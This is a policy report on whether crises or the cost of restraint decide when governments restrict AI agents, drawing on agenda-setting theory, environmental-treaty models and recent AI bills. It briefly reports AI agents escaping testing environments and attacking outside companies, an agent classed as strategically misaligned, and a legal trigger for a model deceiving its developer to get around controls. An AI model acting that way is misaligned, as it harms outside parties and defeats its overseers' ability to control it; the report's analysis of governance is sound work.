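# Do Crises or Costs Decide When AI Agents Are Restricted?

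## The two explanations and the terms they use

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human direction between steps. The leading AI companies are putting much of their effort into agents, and legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to argue about how to govern them. Some researchers would prefer AI that answers questions and makes predictions but takes no actions of its own. Building it would take money and skilled people, which raises the question of whether it is worth building if companies are going to build agents regardless.

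An alternative to agents could be useful even if no government ever restricted them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one partly as a guardrail, which would estimate the harm an agent's next action might do and block the action if the risk were too high. An alternative also has *hedge value* if restrictions may come anyway, since whoever has it can keep working when they do. It has *lever value* if its existence makes restrictions more likely. Bengio and colleagues hope for this too, because they think countries may find it easier to agree on global rules once they can get many of the benefits of AI safely.

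The value of building an alternative depends on why governments restrict AI agents. If they act in response to crises and the cost of restriction hardly matters, people building an alternative can prepare for restrictions but cannot influence when they happen. If cost is what matters, the builders may be able to bring restrictions about sooner by lowering it.

### Agents, non-agents and the cost of holding back

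An AI model running an office vending machine is an example of an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic instructed its model Claude to stock one, set the prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the machine had lost money by the end of the month. A chatbot that only suggests a price when a shopkeeper asks for one is not an agent in this sense, even if it runs on the same model.

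Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "AI agent" in the research literature. Companies also define the term differently. OpenAI's definition stresses that an agent completes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model controls its own steps and tools. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals and how many actions are available to it.

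*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy, meaning how far a system's designers intend it to run without its user, from agency, meaning what its tools allow it to do. A program that can only call a calculator has very little agency, yet it may run all day with nobody watching. A regulator could therefore take tools away from an agent or require a person to oversee it, and the two rules would have different costs.

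*Non-agentic AI* is AI built to answer, predict or explain without taking actions of its own to pursue goals. In the vending-machine case, it would forecast which drinks will sell and leave the ordering to a person. Bengio and colleagues propose one such system, Scientist AI, which would explain data and attach probabilities to its answers. They concede that a user could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach a goal, doing it, and feeding the result back in. So a rule against agents has to apply to the people who run a system as well as the company that trained it.

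In this report, a *restriction* is a binding limit on building, releasing or running AI agents, such as a law that keeps an agent off the market until a regulator has examined it. Laws that require companies to report accidents or let auditors in are *lighter rules*.

The *cost of restraint* is what a country or company gives up by limiting agents, including the ground it loses to rivals that do not. For example, TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* describes a draft Delaware bill that would let AI agents run companies during a 30-month trial, in any lawful business except banking. It reports that many people expect such companies to appear overseas if no US state moves quickly. If Delaware dropped the plan, its cost of restraint would be the registrations that went elsewhere. The cost may fall on people other than those who decide, so a legislator may find it easier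 to impose a heavy cost on an industry with few political allies than a light one on an industry with many.

### A ladder of rules

People arguing about whether governments will "restrict AI" often group together measures that have little in common. From weakest to strongest, these measures are incident reporting, outside audits, approval before release, power to order a shutdown, limits on autonomous operation, and a ban.

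**Incident reporting** requires companies to tell the government when something goes wrong. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires companies to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk coming to pass, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more active system, modelled on those in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences. Companies would settle in advance which events count as incidents and notify an agency promptly when one occurred. The agency would then contain the damage and strengthen defences against future incidents.

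**Outside audit** is an examination by people the company does not employ. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California has signed two bills that prepare for such audits, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Recommendations he released in November 2026 would go further by making independent testing compulsory.

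**Approval before release** shifts the burden to the company, which must wait for permission. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with such a rule, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee in November.

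**Power to order a shutdown** applies to systems already in use. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

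**Limits on autonomous operation** cap how far an agent may go by itself. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes setting the cap by counting actions. If experience has shown that any sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, regulators may treat sequences of T actions as low-risk too, and let agents take T actions in a row without a person. The cap rises only as evidence accumulates. Osogami counts actions because the usual measure, the amount of computation used to train a model, misses abilities that an agent gains by reasoning at length while it runs.

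A **ban** can be permanent or conditional. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid superintelligence outright. Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, citing CNBC).

The order is rough, since a shutdown power that officials never use may cost a company less than a long wait for approval. A single proposal can also span several rungs. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California's November package would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, license auditors, allow the state to order emergency shutdowns, and permit limits on using AI to design AI.

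An explanation can fit one rung and fail on another, as it does in California. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a kill switch. He signed the reporting law in 2025 as a compromise. In September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from testing environments and attacked outside companies, he asked state agencies how to require the audits and the kill switch. That change on audits and shutdowns suggests a crisis at work, but the reporting law came a year before those incidents, and its low cost seems the more natural explanation.

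Few of these rules apply only to agents, which matters to anyone considering funding an alternative. Lieu's bill covers systems based on their training cost and revenue. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A very capable non-agentic system could meet that definition, and it would then have no value as a hedge against restrictions on agents. Osogami's cap on consecutive actions would not restrict the same system.

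### What each explanation claims

Neither explanation belongs to a single author. Both are reconstructions, put together from arguments in several literatures.

In the *crisis-driven model*, governments restrict AI agents when an incident, a warning shot or a geopolitical shift makes the danger too prominent to ignore. The cost of restricting them may affect the details of the rules, but it does not determine when governments adopt them.

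In the *cost-driven model*, governments restrict AI agents when the cost of giving up agents' autonomy falls below what decision-makers will accept. Incidents cause alarm and some lighter rules, but restrictions come only once that cost is low enough.

In the crisis-driven explanation, a *warning shot* is an incident that reveals a larger danger while doing limited harm itself. A *focusing event* is sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. Either may open a *policy window*, a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. Elections can also open one. The US midterms of November 2026, for example, gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.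 The cost-driven model relies more on the *substitute*, a product or method that supplies much of the benefit of a restricted one.

The two models lead to different expectations:

| | Crisis-driven model | Cost-driven model |
|---|---|---|
| When rules come | Soon after an incident | After substitutes improve, with or without an incident |
| Where they come first | In the sector where the harm occurred | In the sector where autonomy is worth least |
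| How strict they are | In proportion to the alarm | As far up the ladder as restraint is cheap |
| Whether they last | They weaken as attention fades | They last while restraint stays cheap and weaken if its cost rises |

Suppose an agent empties several thousand accounts at a large bank. The crisis-driven model predicts rules for agents in banking, probably within a year or two. Under the cost-driven model, banks that earn a great deal from agents will resist, and the first real limits may appear in a different field, such as building permits, where having a clerk sign each decision costs almost nothing. Repeal is the most visible way to weaken a rule after it passes, but not the only one. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, but it has not repealed the law.

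The two explanations are less distinct than the table suggests. Let C be the cost of restraint at a given rung of the ladder, and W the highest cost decision-makers will accept to have that rule. Governments act when C is less than W. A crisis raises W, and a good substitute lowers C. A defender of the cost-driven model can therefore explain any law that follows a disaster by saying that W rose above C, so no case could count against the model. The model is worth testing only if it includes the riskier claim that changes in C account for most of the timing of restrictions.

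There is a theoretical argument that crises alone will do little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the competition to build human-level AI as a race in which coming second is worth almost nothing. The cost of a disaster enters the leader's and the follower's payoffs equally, so it cancels out when the model compares them to find when a competitor will move. A warning shot that makes everyone more afraid therefore does little to change the pressure to move first. The paper makes an exception for a shock severe enough that regulators impose liability, which changes the payoffs themselves. The result concerns competitors in a race and is limited evidence about legislatures, which can act on fear alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats how a warning shot turns into useful change as an open question and calls for historical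 case studies.

The exception points to a way of combining the models: a crisis opens the window, and cost decides what passes through it. Some invented numbers may help. Say that outside audits cost 1, limits on autonomous operation cost 6 and a ban costs 20, while W in an ordinary year is 2. Audits are affordable and nothing above them is. An incident now lifts W to 8, and the limits on autonomous operation pass, though a ban still does not. Two years later attention has moved on and W is back at 2. The limits still cost 6, and companies have a strong case for loosening them. If in the meantime somebody has built a non-agentic system that does most of the same work, the limits may cost only 1.5, and they survive. (Real rules have more inertia than this, because agencies defend their powers and companies that have already paid to comply may not mind a rule that burdens newcomers.)

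Under the combined model, a crisis leads only to reporting duties and audits if restraint is unaffordable. If restraint is affordable but there is no crisis, usually nothing happens because legislators have other business. Stricter limits require both a crisis and affordable restraint. A strict limit that passed in a quiet year simply because it had become cheap would count against the model. So would a ban that followed a disaster and was still in force decades later, despite there being no substitute for what it banned.

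## The case that crises decide when restrictions come

Legislatures leave most problems alone most of the time because they don't have time to address them all. The crisis-driven model starts from this shortage of attention. If the model is right, a rule for AI agents could be sensible and cheap for years and still not pass until something went badly wrong. Political scientists have studied such delays since the 1980s, and their work is the strongest case for the model.

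### How a stalled proposal becomes law

The best-known account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams" of activity.

The problem stream contains the problems that compete for policymakers' attention. Officials learn about them from statistics, evaluations of existing programmes and disasters. Statistics and evaluations often attract little attention by themselves, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021), and a problem usually needs an event to draw attention to it.

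The policy stream contains proposals written by specialists, often years before anyone in power wants them. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are thoroughly thought out, technically workable and easy to put into effect. The politics stream contains elections, lobbying and changes in public mood. Brookings counts even the appointment of a new judge as a change that could matter.

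A policy window opens when a change in problems or politics makes people in power willing to consider something new. Someone then has to present a proposal as a solution to the problem before attention fades. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics, and they often spend years promoting a proposal before a window opens.

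Suppose a bank's agent empties several thousand accounts. The thefts are the problem, and the policy is a bill requiring a person to approve large transfers, which a committee shelved the year before. The politics come from a new majority that campaigned on AI. The senator who wrote the bill reintroduces it within a week. If she had no bill ready, she would need months to draft one, and by then the committee might have moved on to another crisis, such as a hurricane.

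### Which events open a window

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly caught on and the personal experiences of policymakers. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. His definition includes only sudden, rare events that harm, or could harm, a particular place or group of people.

Birkland's definition also requires policymakers and the public to learn of the event at the same time, which is hard for AI incidents to meet. A company that finds its agent misbehaving in a test is the first to know, and can fix the fault and prepare an explanation before it tells the government. An agent's attack on an outside company is much more likely to meet the definition, because the victim can go public first.

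In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. He found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field of policy, and that they can lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) describes how advocates present the event as a failure that their proposal would have prevented, while opponents try to slow the process until alarm gives way to a discussion of what the proposal would cost. So even in this theory cost plays a part, and it matters more the longer a legislature takes.

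Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. The crisis-driven model therefore has a problem like the cost-driven model's. If a disaster leads to no new law, a defender of the model can always say that the disaster wasn't focusing enough. Birkland measured an event's size by deaths and property damage, and its scope by how many people it might reasonably affect, then looked for effects over the following two years. A researcher who sets those measures in advance can avoid the problem, because the results could show that the model is wrong.

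### Why quiet years favour industry

Before an accident, the people a rule would protect are usually badly organised. Suppose agents with access to bank accounts cost each of 100 million customers an expected $5 a year, and a rule that removed the risk would cost five AI companies $60 million a year each. The rule would be worth having, because it would save customers $500 million a year and cost the companies $300 million. But no customer will give up an afternoon to save $5, and most will never hear of the risk, while each company has good reason to hire lobbyists.

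Now suppose agents drain $20,000 from each of 4,000 customers. The total, $80 million, is less than a fifth of the expected annual loss. But 4,000 people now have a strong reason to call their representatives, and journalists have victims to interview. A legislator who sides with the companies has to explain why. The accident has turned a small risk to everyone into a large loss for identifiable people, without making agents any more dangerous than they were the week before.

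Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain how policy changes over decades. A small circle of officials, companies and specialists usually handles an issue out of public view, an arrangement Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Because a legislature can deal with only a few issues at once, it leaves most of them to such circles, and policy hardly changes. When an issue does attract wide attention, the attention is usually hostile. The monopoly then breaks down, and policy may change more in a year than in the previous twenty.

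The crisis-driven model predicts long stability followed by sudden change, but seeing that pattern does not prove the model. The cost of restraint could fall slowly for ten years, and a law could still pass suddenly in the year that cost dropped below what decision-makers would accept. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what changed shortly before the law passed.

Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that high-profile incidents involving discrimination, surveillance or a lack of transparency have already driven shifts in AI policy. They cite the pushback against algorithms that the UK used to select visa applicants, a law on AI in job interviews, and a California law requiring AI systems to identify themselves. These are real effects, but the California law, at least, imposes little burden on companies, so it is weak evidence that a crisis could bring in an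 expensive restriction.

### When a shock leads to an international agreement

A national law may do little good if companies can run the same agents from another country. Many people therefore hope that a warning shot would push governments to agree on a treaty. Past shocks suggest that they lead to treaties only when five conditions are already in place. The 1986 explosion at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl nuclear plant met all five.

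| Condition | After Chernobyl | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions that can convene governments and draft a treaty | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the Soviet Union as a member | None with comparable expertise and standing |
| Clear attribution | The fallout came from one reactor | The developer, the user and the model's own behaviour may all have contributed |
| Harm that crosses borders | Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany | Likely, because agents work over the internet |
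| Political alignment | Foreign pressure, and a Soviet policy of greater openness | Weak while states compete over AI |
| Available solutions | A duty to warn other countries, and a system for sending help | Audits and shutdown powers, mostly still proposals |

Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of the explosion. Shocks that did not meet every condition led to weaker agreements or none. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, did no harm abroad and led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. With COVID-19, attribution failed because governments disagreed about where the virus came from. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

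A handful of famous cases cannot show which of the five conditions mattered, or whether there is a sixth. Chernobyl is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks. It was the most successful warning shot of the nuclear age, but the international agreement it produced was on the lowest rung of the ladder of rules. The conventions required governments to report accidents and created a system for them to help one another afterward, but did not limit how anyone built or ran a reactor.

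### Deciding that something has happened

A crisis cannot prompt an international response if nobody recognises it as a crisis. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs such a response, then tried it on ten incidents.

The procedure has three possible results: "escalate", meaning that countries need to coordinate, "alert", meaning that they should share information or offer support, and "discard". Officials apply eight criteria in order. They first check whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident falls outside the procedure's scope, as military uses may. They then immediately escalate three kinds of incident, even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model),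 and a developer's loss of control. For everything else, they ask whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries, whether it does permanent damage across borders, and whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

The procedure classified five of the ten incidents as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. It worked well on sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI. One alert involved an agent platform that had exposed its database, and the other involved an autonomous agent whose conduct the researchers classed as strategic misalignment. Incidents like these may reveal a lot about future danger while doing too little damage to bring governments together.

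Gomez and colleagues think current laws would miss more than their own procedure does. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion. Even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The researchers found one trigger in the law that does not depend on confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

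They also found that existing rules assess each incident separately, which hides harm that builds up. At the peak of one incident, the chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Millions of such images would rate as severe harm, even though a single one might rate as moderate. Other harms have no clear starting point. For example, OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The researchers suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track fraud losses continually and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Without such a method, the crisis-driven model implies that governments will respond to sudden AI harms and neglect gradual ones, even if the gradual ones are larger.

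### Soares's objection and the replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that a warning shot would help much even if everyone noticed it. He argued this in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), posted under the name So8res.

His evidence is the response to COVID-19. The pandemic gave governments an obvious reason to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more dangerous to study them. People still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but a leak of an engineered virus could plainly do similar damage. By Soares's account, hardly anything stood in the way of a ban except a few researchers who found the work interesting. Governments kept funding it anyway. Restricting AI would be harder, because AI has enormous economic forces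 behind it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares concludes that governments will fail to do that too.

If Soares is right that a ban would have cost little, his example is hard to explain with the cost-driven model too. Governments had a crisis and a low-cost restriction available, and most still did nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, replied that COVID-19 is a single example and that governments can be bad at one task and good at a harder one, so he put the chance of a sane response to AI at perhaps 10 per cent. Other commenters suggested the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals and the slow spread of nuclear weapons as cases in which governments had done well. When Soares posted *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader added the response to the September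 11 attacks, the preparations for the Y2K computer bug and the tracking of asteroids. The last two give little support to the crisis-driven model, because governments acted before any disaster had happened. Kaj Sotala remembered a researcher concluding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is close to the cost-driven model.

COVID-19 may also be a poor test of what focusing events do. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it does not meet the classic definition, because it was not sudden, did not surprise experts and was not confined to one place. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* instead treats the pandemic as a prime example. DeLeo and colleagues seem to be right, at least on Birkland's definition. That weakens Soares's argument about sudden accidents, but the pandemic is still a worrying precedent if the dangers of AI agents emerge as slowly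 as it did.

One commenter on Soares's post recalled that the United States paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, after an uproar in 2011, and later let the pause lapse. A Senate bill to make the pause permanent stalled in 2021. President Trump eventually issued an executive order, after a change of leadership at the National Institutes of Health, according to Wain-Hobson in *Caring, the problem within*. He says the whole effort took 13 years and notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. Kingdon's theory explains this history fairly well, since an election can open a window for policy change when a disaster has not. The history is harder to square with the simpler claim that restrictions come soon after a crisis.

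AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that Soares had focused on the wrong audience. They expected warning shots to influence mainly AI companies, which might do more safety research or adopt specific precautions without any new law. Those changes could reduce the danger considerably, but they would not be restrictions, because a company can drop voluntary precautions whenever it likes.

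Jacob Cannell raised the worse possibility that a frightening demonstration of what AI agents can do might persuade a government that it must get them before its rivals do. When physicists warned that nuclear weapons were feasible, governments believed them and built the weapons as fast as they could.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made quick guesses about how likely it is that a planned response to an AI warning shot would prevent catastrophe. He gave a 75 per cent chance that at least one warning shot occurs, 50 per cent that people worried about AI have a good plan for it, 35 per cent that they have enough influence to carry the plan out, and 5 per cent that the plan then makes the difference between catastrophe and a good future. Multiplying these gives about 0.66 per cent, which Lifland considered high for a problem of this size. On his estimates, even if a warning shot were certain, there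 would be only a 17.5 per cent chance that people carried out a good plan, and half the time they would not have one.

### Familiar incidents and ready-made rules

Repeated incidents may alarm people less over time. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an effective warning shot must come early enough to act on, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and be unexpected. If agents misbehave a little more seriously every few months, each incident is less surprising than the last, and people may come to see such incidents as normal.

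In research on disasters, DeLeo and colleagues report that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, rather than after single events. The same may be true of AI incidents, though a tenth incident that resembles the previous nine probably adds little, while one that does a new kind of harm may make people reconsider the earlier ones.

People also have to agree that an incident was a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether an incident is evidence of a deep problem or a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. In reply to Soares, Oliver Habryka similarly predicted that after an AI accident, some people will say that the company's chief executive was evil and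 that nothing follows about AI in general. If legislators accept that explanation, they may punish one company and leave its competitors' agents alone.

Even when a crisis alarms everyone, it does not determine which rule they adopt. School shootings in the United States attract intense attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland concluded in 2019 that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create policies by themselves. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened a window for AI policy, but two years later Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window had been too small for everything advocates tried to get through it.

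In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas "lying around". So he thought economists like himself should develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians were ready for them.

Prepared options therefore matter even if crises alone decide the timing. After the bank thefts, a senator who has only a shutdown bill ready will probably propose it. If a few banks have already spent a year using a non-agentic system that flags suspicious transfers and leaves the decision to a clerk, she can instead propose keeping agents out of customers' accounts and cite a working alternative. Somebody has to build and test that system before the thefts. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost no one is working on what to do when a warning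 shot comes, and that ambiguous warning shots especially need preparation.

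## The case that the cost of restraint decides

According to the cost-driven model, changes in the cost of restricting agents explain most of the timing of restrictions. Even when a senator has a bill ready and the public is frightened, she has to persuade her colleagues that the rule is worth its cost. Banks will tell them how much losing agents would cost, and some of those banks employ their voters. The arguments for the model come from economics and from international relations, where researchers have studied why some governments press for strict environmental treaties and others resist them.

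### The decision rule

According to the model, governments restrict AI agents when the expected harm they would avoid, as decision-makers value it, exceeds the cost of restraint:

w × Δp × H > C

H is the harm a disaster would do, and Δp is how much the rule would reduce the disaster's probability. The weight w is how much decision-makers care about the harm. It may be well below 1 if the victims live abroad or would never know whom to blame, and above 1 just after a frightening accident. The three terms on the left make up W, the highest cost decision-makers will accept.

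Suppose agents could cause a $20 billion loss at the country's banks, and requiring clerks to approve large transfers would cut the yearly chance of this from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The rule would prevent an expected $600 million of losses a year. If legislators gave these losses half weight, they would accept a cost of up to $300 million. The clerks and delays would cost $1 billion, so the rule would fail. A scare that made legislators give the losses full weight would raise the limit only to $600 million. But if a non-agentic system could check transfers well enough that only a few clerks were needed, and the total cost were $200 million, the rule would be worth passing without a scare.

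The cost of restricting AI agents is also more concrete than the harm a restriction is meant to prevent. A company can tell legislators now how many customers it would lose, but they can dispute the likelihood of a disaster until one happens.

### Pushers, draggers and the countries in between

In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta applied similar reasoning to environmental treaties. Their model, which they restated in *National Self-interest* (2002), uses two factors to predict how strict a treaty a country will want. One is the country's vulnerability, meaning how much damage the pollution does to it, and the other is its abatement cost, meaning what it would pay to reduce the pollution.

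| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

The same table can describe countries' positions on AI agents. A country where nearly everyone banks online and no company builds agents would push for strict international rules, because agents could do it a lot of harm and restricting them would cost it little. If that country also had a large AI industry, it would be an intermediate, which wants protection but hesitates because of the cost. A country with the industry but little online banking would be a dragger, and a country with neither would be a bystander.

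If someone built a non-agentic system that did most of the same work, restraint would become cheap for every country. The intermediate would then become a pusher, but the dragger would become only a bystander, with no reason to resist the treaty or to campaign for it. So even in a model built around cost, a good substitute may not be enough if few countries feel threatened.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested their model on the ozone treaty and on a European protocol to reduce sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain. It did well on ozone, where countries also became more willing to accept strict rules as abatement costs fell. On acid rain it explained only the pushers, because most other countries were passive regardless of what the model predicted.

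Later studies gave mixed support. Rowlands applied the model to climate policy in 1995 and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Guessing among his three kinds of response would have got about eight right if the three were equally common. Kawashima interviewed experts in five industrialised countries in 1997. The Americans stressed the high cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions, as the model would suggest. But in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the scientific evidence.

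Some critics wanted to simplify the model by dropping vulnerability and keeping only cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta objected that cost alone could not explain why a country would ever accept an expensive remedy. Their example was West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s when Germans learned how badly it had damaged their forests. This case looks more like the crisis-driven model, although the damage had built up gradually.

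Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also expect that after signing a treaty, countries will comply less fully the more compliance costs them, and a dragger that signs may hardly comply at all. If a disaster frightened governments into a treaty on agents while restraint was still expensive, some might sign it and not enforce it.

### Why a company might change sides

Who pays for restraint matters more than its total cost to a country. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones. A rule that costs five AI companies $300 million in total may therefore be harder to pass than one that costs 100 million bank customers $1 billion, because each company would lose an average of $60 million and each customer only $10.

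The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation as well as block it, and shape it to their advantage, such as by making it hard for newcomers to compete. Companies in the same industry may therefore disagree about a rule, for instance when a substitute for what it restricts becomes available.

Suppose a limit on autonomous transfers would cost each of the five companies $60 million a year in lost sales. All five oppose it. Then one of them builds a non-agentic system that banks could use instead. That company would still lose $60 million in agent sales under the limit, but it would gain $150 million from banks that had been buying agents from its rivals. Because it would be $90 million better off, its lobbyists start supporting the limit. The other four can no longer tell legislators that the whole industry thinks the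 rule is unworkable.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries behaved similarly. In negotiations on both ozone and acid rain, countries that hoped to sell abatement technology favoured stricter rules. It may therefore matter who owns a substitute for agents. If researchers give the substitute away, they lower the cost of restraint for everyone, but no company gains much by lobbying for the restriction.

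### How dependence raises the cost

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, a difficulty with waiting for the evidence. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A bank that stopped using agents after six months could go back to its old procedures. After six years, the clerks who knew those procedures would have left and the bank would have rebuilt its software around agents, so restricting agents then would cost the bank far more, even if they had not improved.

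*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates the dilemma. Amodei thinks that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act as agents and researchers could have learned little from them with the extra time. Researchers could learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, but companies have now built their businesses on those models.

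The sums at stake have grown quickly. A private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that by September 2026 the company was preparing a stock-market listing with an expected value above $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic had had two profitable quarters in a row and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

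These figures reflect investors' hopes more than customers' spending, and none of them separates agents from chatbots. A restriction on agents would put only part of the business at risk. If agents brought in 40 per cent of a company's revenue, and the customers behind three-quarters of that revenue would accept a version that asked a person before acting, the restriction would cost the company 10 per cent of its revenue. So a company's total value can make restricting agents look more expensive than it is.

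Technical progress can also lower the cost of restraint. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that it often reduces the cost of cutting pollution, and better non-agentic systems would likewise reduce the cost of restricting agents. That cost will therefore fall only if substitutes improve faster than dependence on agents grows. An early substitute has an advantage because fewer businesses will have reorganised around agents.

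### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

AI companies make a similar calculation when they decide whether to hold back their own models. Their policies are voluntary, so they aren't restrictions, but the people who write them know the costs better than legislators do.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under this version, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

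Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise, so Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

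The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people make new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go much further and make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal such a model. Anthropic aims to follow these stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

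The policy's argument is about danger to the world, with little about the company's profits. The accompanying announcement covers cost more directly. In it, Anthropic reports that it introduced its existing safeguards alone and at "reasonable costs", but warns that this may not be true of stronger ones, some of which might be impossible for any company to introduce by itself. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

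An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

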